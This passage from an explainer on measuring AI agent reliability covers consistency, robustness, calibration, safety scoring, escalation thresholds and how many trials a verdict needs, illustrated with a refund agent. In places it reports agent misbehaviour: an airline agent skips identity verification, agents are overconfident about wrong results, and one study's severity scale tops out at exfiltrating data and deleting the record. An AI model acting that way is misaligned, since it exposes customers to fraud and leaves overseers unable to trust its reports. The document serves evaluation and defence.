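The comparison of fault types is even weaker. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the agents succeeded in 75 of 80 trials with rate limits and 77 of 80 with mixed faults. Gupta also advises teams to expect 70–80% success in production if a benchmark shows 90%, although the experiment included no production traffic. Both models are now at least about two years old. The shop can reuse the method, especially using code to compare end states, but the 8.8-point drop isn't a reliable predictor of how a current agent will do.

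### When 80 successes become 72

The fall from 80 to 72 successes gives a ratio of 0.90. If the shop treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.06

That is 6 percentage points, so the observed difference of 8 points could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be between a gain of 4 points and a loss of 20.

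But both runs used the same 100 tasks, and the shop can compare them task by task. A task that passes both times, or fails both times, says nothing about whether the change did harm. Only the tasks whose result flipped matter. If b tasks went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass, out of n tasks, then:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

All three rows of this table have a ratio of 0.90.

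| Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Standard error | Chance of so uneven a split if rewording has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.7 points | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 points | 4% |
| 24 | 16 | 6.3 points | 27% |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues also used to compare results before and after their repair step. With eight flips in one direction and none in the other, the shop can be fairly sure that the rewording did harm, but with 24 flips in one direction and 16 in the other, it has little evidence either way.

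Pairing therefore helps most when the agent is consistent. Version B's result would change between pass and fail on about 32 of the 100 tasks across two runs with nothing changed, and a paired comparison would be no more precise than an unpaired one. Running every task several times under both conditions reduces this noise, because the shop can then compare each task's success rates instead of single results.

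Measuring robustness only on tasks that passed before the change can overstate the harm, because some of them would fail on a rerun anyway. If B passes 80 tasks and the shop reruns those 80 unchanged, about 16 will fail, giving a measured robustness of 0.80 even though nothing changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use only previously passed tasks to exclude errors the model was already making, and their temperature of zero limits the problem. Rerunning the original suite as a control shows how much of a drop comes from chance.

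The cap causes a smaller error of the same kind, because it discards lucky second runs and keeps unlucky ones. With 100 tasks, an agent like B would score about 0.97 on average even if the change had no effect on it.

Rabanser and colleagues average the three ratios into a single robustness score. An agent that scores 1 on both faults and interface changes but keeps only 70% of its accuracy on reworded requests still gets 0.90 overall. The shop can't control how its customers write, so it should set a separate minimum score for reworded requests.

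## Measuring whether an agent knows when it fails and how much harm its failures do

Suppose the shop's agent handles 80% of requests correctly, however customers word them and even when a tool times out. The shop still has to deal with the other 20%, which is much easier if the agent signals doubt about the wrong refunds before any money is sent, or if the mistakes are small. Predictability measures the first of these, and safety measures the second.

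### Asking the agent how sure it is

After an agent finishes a task, Rabanser and colleagues give it the full conversation history and ask it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They also ask it to consider whether it encountered errors, completed every step and had reliable information. A score of 0–20 means the result is probably wrong, and 81–100 means the agent is highly certain. If the reply contains no usable number, the software estimates one from the errors during the run.

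Confidence can also be estimated in other ways. *LoMASA* (2026), a system that prepares sales quotes, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the options it is choosing between. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features of the whole trajectory, such as how uncertain the model was in its early steps. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-report because providers of models such as Claude don't expose the internal probabilities, a trained predictor needs graded examples for each model, and a separate judge adds delay and cost. Their results therefore describe the confidence that agents report, and another method might give a better estimate for the same agent.

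The agent gives its confidence score only after finishing the kettle task, when the shop has already paid the $40 refund. To use the score in time, the harness has to hold the refund as a draft, prompt the agent for its confidence, and only then pay the refund or pass the draft to staff.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Let c be the stated confidence in a trial, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it failed. Calibration measures whether the stated numbers match actual success rates. Testers sort the N trials into bins by confidence (say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compare the average confidence in each bin with its success rate, and weight the gaps by the number of trials n in each bin:

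calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. Testers form every possible pair of one success and one failure:

discrimination = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Statisticians call this the AUROC. It is 1 if every success has higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 if confidence separates them no better than chance. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues counts a tie as 0, so an agent that always stated the same confidence would score 0. The usual version, given here, counts a tie as half.

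The Brier score combines the two properties:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it states a confidence of c, its expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when c = p. For a task with an 80% chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.16 if the agent states 80% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

The table compares three agents that each succeed on 80 of the 100 tasks.

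| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on 80 tasks (76 succeed), 20% on the other 20 (4 succeed) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 60% on those same 80 tasks, 50% on the other 20 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The agent that always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which refunds to check. A clerk with time to check 20 refunds would have to pick them at random and would find about 4 of the 20 mistakes. With either of the other agents, she could check the 20 refunds with the lowest confidence and find 16 of the mistakes.

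The agent that says 60% or 50% nevertheless has the lowest Brier score. The shop can correct this agent's numbers, because graded trials will show that it succeeds 95% of the time when it says 60% and 20% of the time when it says 50%. No such correction can help an agent that always gives the same number. Rabanser and colleagues summarize predictability with the Brier score alone, so the shop should measure discrimination separately.

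An agent's average confidence can also match its accuracy even when it is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, inferred models' confidence in their own accuracy from how often they passed a decision to a person. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. A refund agent could be overconfident about gift cards and underconfident about everything else, and still look well calibrated on average.

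### Sending doubtful cases to people

A gate can approve an agent on the condition that staff handle every case below a confidence threshold. Suppose the 100 tasks gave these results:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases sent to staff | Cases left to the agent | Wrong among those left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 60% | 15 | 85 | 10 | 12% |
| 80% | 30 | 70 | 4 | 6% |
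| 90% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% |

If the shop can accept errors in 6% of the refunds that nobody checks, it sets the threshold at 80% and plans for staff to handle 30 of every 100 requests. The agent doesn't have to be well calibrated for this, because the shop measures the error rate in graded trials. *LoMASA* also chooses its thresholds to meet a target error rate.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together:

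reliability = agent's share × agent's success rate on that share + staff's share × staff's success rate

With the 80% threshold, the agent gets 66 of its 70 cases right. If staff get 98% of theirs right, overall accuracy is 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 95.4%. Staff would need to get about 97% right to meet a target of 95%, and they may do worse than usual because they get the hard cases. Chatrath and colleagues also insist on choosing the threshold with one set of cases and testing it on another, because the good results that led to its choice will have been partly luck.

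They applied the method to 16 agents that audited patient records, using 750 cases. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital that picked GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would need 96 more reviews per thousand cases.

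Both shares are surprisingly large. If reviewers never made mistakes, sending them a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would be enough to raise its accuracy to 76%. The rest of the reviewing is presumably needed for the statistical margin the method requires and to make up for reviewers' own errors, so a team with different assumptions could get quite different shares.

The shop can also derive a threshold from costs. Acting on a case costs (1 − p) × the cost of a mistake, on average, and passing it on costs one staff check. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the agent should act only if:

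p > 1 − cost of a check / cost of a mistake

If a check costs $3 and a wrong refund costs $30, the threshold is 90%. Calibration does matter here, because an agent that overstates its chances by 10 points will pay refunds without a check when their true chance of being right is only 80%. The formula also assumes that a check always catches the mistake.

Letting the agent decide when to escalate is riskier than checking a threshold in code. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini chose each option half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano still passed half the predictions to a person at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted where this even split occurred. When the prompt said that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini's share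 of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. Larger and newer models may do better, but the shop should compare the accuracy with a threshold in the harness, since this takes only one line of code.

### How well agents recognise their own failures

Calibration has improved a lot. On Princeton's tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) scored 0.36, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 0.77, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 0.89. Among recent models, Claude models are generally the best calibrated.

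Discrimination has improved less consistently. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, with GPT-5.5 near the top at 0.74. Newer models have generally improved on *τ-bench*'s airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest do worse than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent may be better able to judge how it has done because it has a narrower choice of actions and can see the customer's reactions.

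Even on the airline tasks, the agents' confidence was little help in choosing which cases to trust. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the most confident trials, accuracy for most models rose no more than it would have with a random choice. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Nearly all the agents were also badly overconfident on these tasks. The airline tasks are the closest match to refunds, so the shop should assume that agents will report high confidence in many wrong refunds until its own trials show otherwise. The evidence is limited, though, because strong agents failed few of the 26 tasks.

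The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence after every task. Only three of the 15 agents, including GPT-5.5, scored better than they would have by always reporting their own average accuracy. The score from this constant answer rises from 0.75 to 0.84 as accuracy goes from 50% to 80%, so a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become better at spotting its failures.

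Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a fresh copy of each model to review the code changes that the model had produced for 100 difficult programming tasks.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
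| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Discrimination was slightly higher when the reviewer saw only the task and the existing code, before any attempt. The differences were too small to be sure of, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer's confidence rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after it, but the solution failed.

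Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that received a confidence of 70% or more from 72% to 45% across the three models, but raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, which is what the shop wants, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. For GPT, it fell by about the same amount on both. Fitting a curve to GPT's ordinary answers reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it was asked to look for bugs. Calibration is therefore easy to fix afterwards, but the curve doesn't change how the cases are ranked, so discrimination (the ability to tell failures from successes) has to come from the agent or a better signal.

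Training can improve both to some extent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. The trained agent could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

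This limit affects the shop's two versions differently. Version A always fails the same tasks, so it can predict its failures just by recognising gift-card orders. Version B has the same 80% chance of success on every task, so 80% is the best estimate it can give beforehand. To give a more useful estimate, it has to notice when an attempt has gone wrong.

Hathidara also tested a predictor that used only the agent's step count and output length. On recorded runs, it did better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. The shop should try something equally simple, such as sending staff every refund that took unusually many tool calls, before it relies on the agent's self-assessment.

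### Broken rules and how bad they are

For the safety axis, Rabanser and colleagues give their GPT-4o judge a list of constraints. On the airline tasks, the agent must verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, make no change the customer didn't ask for, and not bend policy because of an emotional appeal or a false claim of authority. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation:

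compliance = tasks without a violation / all tasks

The judge also rates errors from 0 to 10, and the software converts the ratings to weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The harm score covers only the tasks with violations:

harm score = 1 − average weight of the tasks with a violation

The combined score multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are:

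safety = 1 − violation rate × average weight = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 5 of 100 tasks. It pays a stranger once (weight 1) and misquotes the returns policy four times (weight 0.25 each). Compliance is 0.95, the average weight is 0.4, the harm score is 0.60 and safety is 0.98. If developers fix the misquotes, compliance and safety both rise to 0.99, but the harm score drops to 0, the worst possible, because the only remaining violation is severe. A shop that looked only at the harm score would therefore reject the improved agent.

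A different weakness of the combined score is that it treats a 1% rate of severe violations the same as a 4% rate of minor ones, because its weights count one severe violation as four minor ones. If the developers had stopped the payment to the stranger and left the four misquotes, safety would also be 0.99. But if paying a stranger costs the shop $400 and a misquote costs $5 of a clerk's time, one such payment does as much harm as 80 misquotes.

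The shop could use its own costs as weights, but averages still make rare disasters look small, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe harm. This limit can apply to the probability of a specific event, such as a payment to the wrong person, or to the average loss in the worst few percent of cases (conditional value at risk). In the example, the worst 1% of tasks have an average weight of 1 for the version that pays a stranger and 0.25 for the version that misquotes the policy, so conditional value at risk distinguishes the two versions.

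The conversion from ratings to weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions label a rating of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposed personal data as an example, but the software treats that range as medium and gives it half the full weight. A team that reuses the method should check these cut-offs first.

### Fewer violations, but still wrong refunds

Recent models break far fewer rules than older ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku violated a constraint on 33% of tasks, GPT-5.5 on 4%, and the most accurate agent on 1%. On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. These errors are a concern for a refund agent, although code can catch many of them without a judge.

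The violations that remain are not clearly milder. Rabanser and colleagues describe harm scores as generally high, meaning that most violations were low to moderate in severity. But ten of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker score 0.50 or less, so their violations average medium severity or worse. GPT-5.5 scores 0.45, hardly better than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.40. According to Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, the paper's charts show medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 26 airline tasks, that would be about two and three tasks respectively, too few to rank the models. Such rates would still concern a business that handles 1,000 requests a day.

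All these severity figures depend on a judge, and when violations are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that cause damage while carrying out ordinary requests on a computer, and it also has a grader assign a score from 0 to 100. The grader considers whether the damage can be undone and how far it spreads, but the reference points on the scale mostly describe how clearly the agent did harm, so a small but obvious loss could score 100.

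*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) computes severity from the recorded actions instead of relying on this kind of judgement. It uses seven levels. The lowest is doing only what the user asked, and the highest is sending data out and then deleting the record of it. Levels in between include permanently deleting a file and sending data to an outside address. Each trajectory gets the level of its worst action. In one test, a defence stopped every attack by the usual pass-or-fail count but still let through an action that reached beyond the user's own account.

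The shop could write a similar scale for refunds. Underpaying a customer would rank low because staff can send the rest, and overpaying her would rank higher because she may not return the money. Paying a stranger would rank higher still, and changing the card on a customer's account so that future refunds go to a stranger would rank highest. Software can detect all of these errors from the database, so two versions will get the same level for the same action. People still have to choose the order of the levels, and the scale won't cover harm done only in words, such as a false promise.

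The safety score excludes deliberate attacks, so even a perfect score is little evidence that an agent can resist fraud. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder and nobody loses anything, but someone who guessed a reference could get in the same way. Such a shortcut might appear in 1% of trials in tests of ordinary requests, but a thief who discovers it will use it every time. The shop therefore needs separate tests in which the customer is trying to steal.

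## Whether more capable agents make reliability measures unnecessary

The shop could skip much of this testing if developers could work on accuracy and count on reliability to follow. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would work for a perfect agent, but they call the argument practically empty because today's agents are far from perfect. An agent that always succeeds gives the same result every time, copes with bad spelling and broken tools, and is right to report 100% confidence. The researchers compare this to fairness: a classifier that never makes mistakes can't make more of them for one group of people than for another.

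### What high accuracy guarantees

Outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is a task's success rate, and the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. So if a is the agent's accuracy:

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × variance of p across tasks

The variance can't be negative, so consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the score of an agent like version B. For similar reasons, pass^5 is between a⁵ and a.

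| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest chance that two trials agree | Possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 3–50% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 52% | 8–60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 82% | 59–90% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 98% | 95–99% |

An agent with 60% accuracy could be almost perfectly consistent or almost completely erratic, and only repeated trials will show which. Measuring consistency adds little at 99% accuracy, because the consistency score has to fall between 0.96 and 1.

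High accuracy can also make a separate robustness score unnecessary, but only if the suite includes the difficult conditions. An agent that passes 99% of neatly worded requests might still do badly on messy ones. But if half the tasks have messy wording and the agent passes 99% of the whole suite, it passes at least 98% of the messy half, even if every failure is there. The shop still has to write and run the reworded tasks, so skipping the separate score saves little work.

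### The remaining 1%

Accuracy doesn't limit how much harm each failure does. A 99% accurate agent that handles 1,000 requests a day gets ten wrong. Those ten errors cost $50 if each underpays a customer by $5, and $4,000 if each pays $400 to a stranger.

Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the agent can point out its mistakes. If it gets ten of 1,000 cases wrong but reports 99% confidence in every case, a clerk would have to read all 1,000 to be sure of finding the ten errors.

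In *New Paper*, the Princeton researchers think people would not tolerate errors on an unpredictable 1% of tasks, at least from agents working alone where the stakes are high. They say such agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt that LLM agents are on track to reach it. For the shop, that means between one mistake a day and one every hundred days.

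The range is a judgement, and a shop whose worst possible mistake costs $40 could reasonably accept 99%. The shop can also limit the damage directly by setting its payment tool to block any refund above the order's price or to a different card. The agent then can't send $400 to a stranger through that tool, whatever its accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This is a good reason for researchers to keep measuring reliability, but it matters less to the shop because a new benchmark doesn't make refunding a kettle any harder. The shop's tasks get harder only if it gives the agent new work, such as splitting refunds between gift cards and credit cards.

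### Two years of models on the Princeton tracker

Princeton reports that over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability, a score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Three of the 15 models illustrate the trend. The airline reliability scores are estimates calculated from the tracker's averages.

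| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | Airline accuracy | Airline reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | about 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.72 | 60.3% | about 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | about 0.9 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while consistency rose from 0.59 to 0.61 and predictability from 0.78 to 0.80. Most of the gain in overall reliability came from robustness. Princeton makes the stronger claim that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. It is probably comparing GPT-5.5 with the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer, which it also tested.

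These results show that accuracy can rise a lot without making an agent more consistent. They don't refute the argument about highly accurate agents, because none of the 15 averages more than 80% accuracy. The minimum possible consistency is 0.11 at GPT-5.2's GAIA accuracy and 0.07 at GPT-5.5's, so the change in accuracy between them didn't require consistency to rise.

The same data can also support the other side, because accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But part of that correlation comes from the Brier score, the measure of predictability, which can rise just because an agent succeeds more often. *New Paper* says its measures were designed to prevent this.

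How large the improvement looks depends heavily on the choice of weights. The least reliable agent scores 0.69 and the most reliable 0.87, and predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference. If the score left predictability out, the two agents would score 0.82 and 0.88. Counting only predictability would give 0.43 and 0.84, a large improvement.

How small the reliability gains look also depends on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, the failure rate fell by about two-thirds, from 83% for Claude 3 Haiku to 29% for GPT-5.5. The gap between reliability and a perfect score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Reliability still improved more slowly, but the difference is smaller than in the raw gains. *New Paper* notes that a straight line through the trend would reach 100% reliability in three years. The researchers don't expect that, because they think going from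 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Comparing agents with similar accuracy is a better test of whether reliability measures are redundant. Three agents on the tracker succeed 50% to 53% of the time, and their overall reliability ranges from 0.73 to 0.80. Three others succeed 79% to 80% of the time and score 0.84 to 0.86, so the overall score barely separates them. Their discrimination differs more, at 0.54 for the most accurate of the three, which is hardly better than chance, and about 0.65 for the other two. A shop that planned to send doubtful refunds to staff would want to know this before choosing the most accurate agent.

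An overall reliability score can't replace accuracy either. Princeton gives the same GAIA reliability score, 0.82, to an agent that answers 26% of questions correctly and one that answers 76% correctly.

The researchers chose their measures before running the experiments, which reduces the risk that they picked measures that fit their thesis. But they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and say other harnesses could give quite different results. The newest models on the tracker date from May 2026, so evidence about later agents has to come from elsewhere.

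### Newer agents

On some tasks, the best agents have become very consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that require long chains of calls to other software. Requiring all five runs to succeed lowered the success rates of the leading models by only 1.8 to 3.8 points, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini. An agent with a 90% chance of success in each run of every task would have lost 31 points, so the leading models were much more consistent than their accuracy alone guaranteed.

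*EarthRecord* (2026) found something similar with agents that answer questions about satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 of 226 questions correctly in all three runs, answered 20 incorrectly in all three, and had mixed results on the other 13. About four-fifths of its wrong answers were on the 20 questions it missed every time. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, had mixed results on 100 questions.

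On harder tasks, however, the more accurate agent can be the less consistent one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each of a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. But Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus on only 9. Opus solved more tasks at least once, 47 against Astra's 36. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best should prefer Opus. A team that gets one attempt may prefer Astra, but a release gate based on accuracy would choose Opus for that team too.

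On the same benchmark, a steady average hid erratic behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score across runs of the suite, but its scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. The overall score stayed stable because the ups and downs on different tasks cancelled out. A shop that reran its suite and got 90% each time could wrongly conclude that version B performs consistently on each task.

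Li, Ko and colleagues tested agents on business tasks, which are closer to handling refunds. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of trials, 9 points behind Claude Opus 5. It passed all 20 trials on 17.6% of tasks, 30 points behind. Claude Opus 5 was better on both measures, but the accuracy gap greatly understated the difference a customer might notice.

Accuracy often ranks agents in roughly the same order as reliability. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, the ranking by success on a single attempt had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by success on all five attempts. A company choosing among a dozen models could use accuracy to make a shortlist and run repeated trials only on the last two or three.

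### Easy questions, sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models that are much closer to perfect. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers.

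The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. For the best models, most of this drop is caused by something other than inconsistency.

| GPT-6.2 Astra | Score |
|---|---|
| One question, one try | 97.8% |
| One question, four tries all correct | 97.5% |
| Four related questions, four tries each, all correct | 92.4% |

Repeating a question lowered Astra's score by 0.3 points and the other four models' scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Nearly all the rest of the drop comes from counting four questions as one. A model that answers 97% of unrelated questions correctly will get four in a row right 89% of the time, which is not far from 86%. The consistency part of the test therefore supports the view that repeated trials add little when accuracy is this high.

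The results on related questions give more support to Rabanser and colleagues. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a group of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and seldom on the others. Someone who tested only a different version would have concluded that the models could handle that kind of question. The shop could make the same mistake if its suite has only one broken-kettle task.

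The test also shows that small changes in accuracy can matter when accuracy is near 100%. With less time to reason, Astra's accuracy on single tries fell by 3 points, to 94.9%, and its score on the strictest measure fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. The share of wrong answers on single tries more than doubled, from 2.2% to 5.1%, but a shop that cut reasoning to save money might dismiss the 3-point drop in accuracy as noise. At this level of accuracy, the shop should compare failure rates rather than success rates.

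The 86% from *Humanity's First Exam* does not estimate how many refunds an agent would get right, because the exam tests models on questions rather than agents on tasks. The models had no tools or database and gave one reply, because Kelly and colleagues wanted to exclude the effects of the harness. They also kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so error rates on everyday questions may be lower. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which affects the shop mainly if customers send photos of their broken kettles. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it in later steps.

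If an agent passes 99% of a suite that includes messy requests and failing tools, the shop can reasonably stop scoring consistency and robustness separately and instead read the remaining failures to see how much harm they would do. But it first has to establish that the agent's true success rate is 99%, which takes more than running 100 tasks once each.

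## How many trials a verdict needs and what they cost

If the shop runs its 100 tasks once and 90 pass, the agent's true success rate may not be 90%. Another 100 customers would have brought different problems, and the agent would have made different random choices. The standard error measures the likely size of this sampling error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 independent trials, the standard error of its measured success rate is 3 percentage points, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

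A release gate that requires at least 90 successes in 100 trials will therefore sometimes give the wrong verdict. A version with a true success rate of 85% has a 10% chance of passing, and one with a true success rate of 92% has an 18% chance of failing. If a developer runs the gate three times and keeps the best result, the weaker version's chance of passing rises to 27%.

Results on a single task can vary much more between runs. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A comparison based only on the first run would therefore favor Qwen, while one based only on the third would favor Gemini.

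Even a large suite doesn't average out all the variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the same setup each time, an agent's best run beat its worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent.

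### The rule of three

A suite with no failures also leaves room for doubt. If the agent's failure rate is f, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The shop can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is the f that solves:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 100 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean nearly 30 failures a day for a shop with 1,000 daily requests. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Showing the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy that the Princeton researchers want from unsupervised agents would take 3,000 to 300,000 such trials.

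Even a good agent that fails only once in 1,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300, and so of missing this standard. The shop can allow one failure, but then it needs about 473 trials to support the same claim. It has to choose the rule before testing, because adding trials only after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass that the calculation doesn't account for.

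### Why repeats can't replace new tasks

Running the kettle task 300 times without a failure would show that the agent can handle that kettle, but not that it can handle gift cards. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which ran each pairing it tested 52 times on one coding task, contrasts this design with the ten runs on 500 tasks by Bjarnason and colleagues. Repeating one task many times shows in detail how much results vary on that task, while running many tasks shows more about how an agent does across them.

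The difference can be calculated. Suppose the suite has n tasks with k trials each, the agent's accuracy is a, and v is the variance of its success rate from task to task. If the tasks are a random sample of the requests that customers make, then:

standard error² = v / n + (a × (1 − a) − v) / (n × k)

Repeating tasks shrinks only the second term. Version A always passes 90 tasks and always fails the ten gift-card tasks, so v is 0.09 and the second term is zero. Its standard error is 3 points with either one or five trials per task. If B instead has a 90% chance of success on every task, its v is zero, and five trials per task cut its standard error from 3 points to 1.3.

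The same limit applies to the rule of three. If an agent like A passes 100 tasks three times each, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 100 independent trials, so the shop can rule out only failure rates above 3%.

For most agents, scores vary both between tasks and between repeated runs of the same task. Princeton's scores for GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks imply that differences between tasks caused about 60% of the variance. With that share, the shop learns about as much about accuracy from running each task five times as from running 1.5 times as many tasks once each. The estimate is rough because it rests on 26 tasks.

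Rerunning a fixed suite can make a result look more certain than it is. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on 500 bugs in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. That spread describes only how the agent does on those bugs. A single run on 500 newly chosen bugs would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is the uncertainty in estimating how the agent would do on similar bugs.

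New tasks take longer to produce than repeats, because someone has to write each task and check its grader, while a repeat requires only computing. The shop needs some repeats to measure pass^k, but to get a better estimate of accuracy, it should spend any extra time writing new tasks.

### Detecting a fall from 90% to 80%

Suppose the current version succeeds 90% of the time, and the shop wants to detect a candidate that succeeds only 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a candidate that still succeeds 90% of the time, and a 10% chance of missing one that succeeds only 80% of the time.

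If the shop knows the old rate exactly, it only has to test the candidate. It needs a cut-off that is 1.645 standard errors below 90%, to limit false alarms, and 1.28 standard errors above 80%, to limit misses. The two distances have to add up to the 10-point gap:

0.10 = 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n) + 1.28 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n)

Solving the approximate formula for n gives about 100 trials, with a cut-off near 85%. With exactly 100 trials, flagging any candidate with fewer than 85 successes gives 4% false alarms and 13% misses.

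Usually the shop has only an estimate of the old rate, and the errors in both estimates count:

0.10 = (1.645 + 1.28) × √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n)

This gives about 214 trials for each version, or 428 in all. The number rises steeply as the fall gets smaller.

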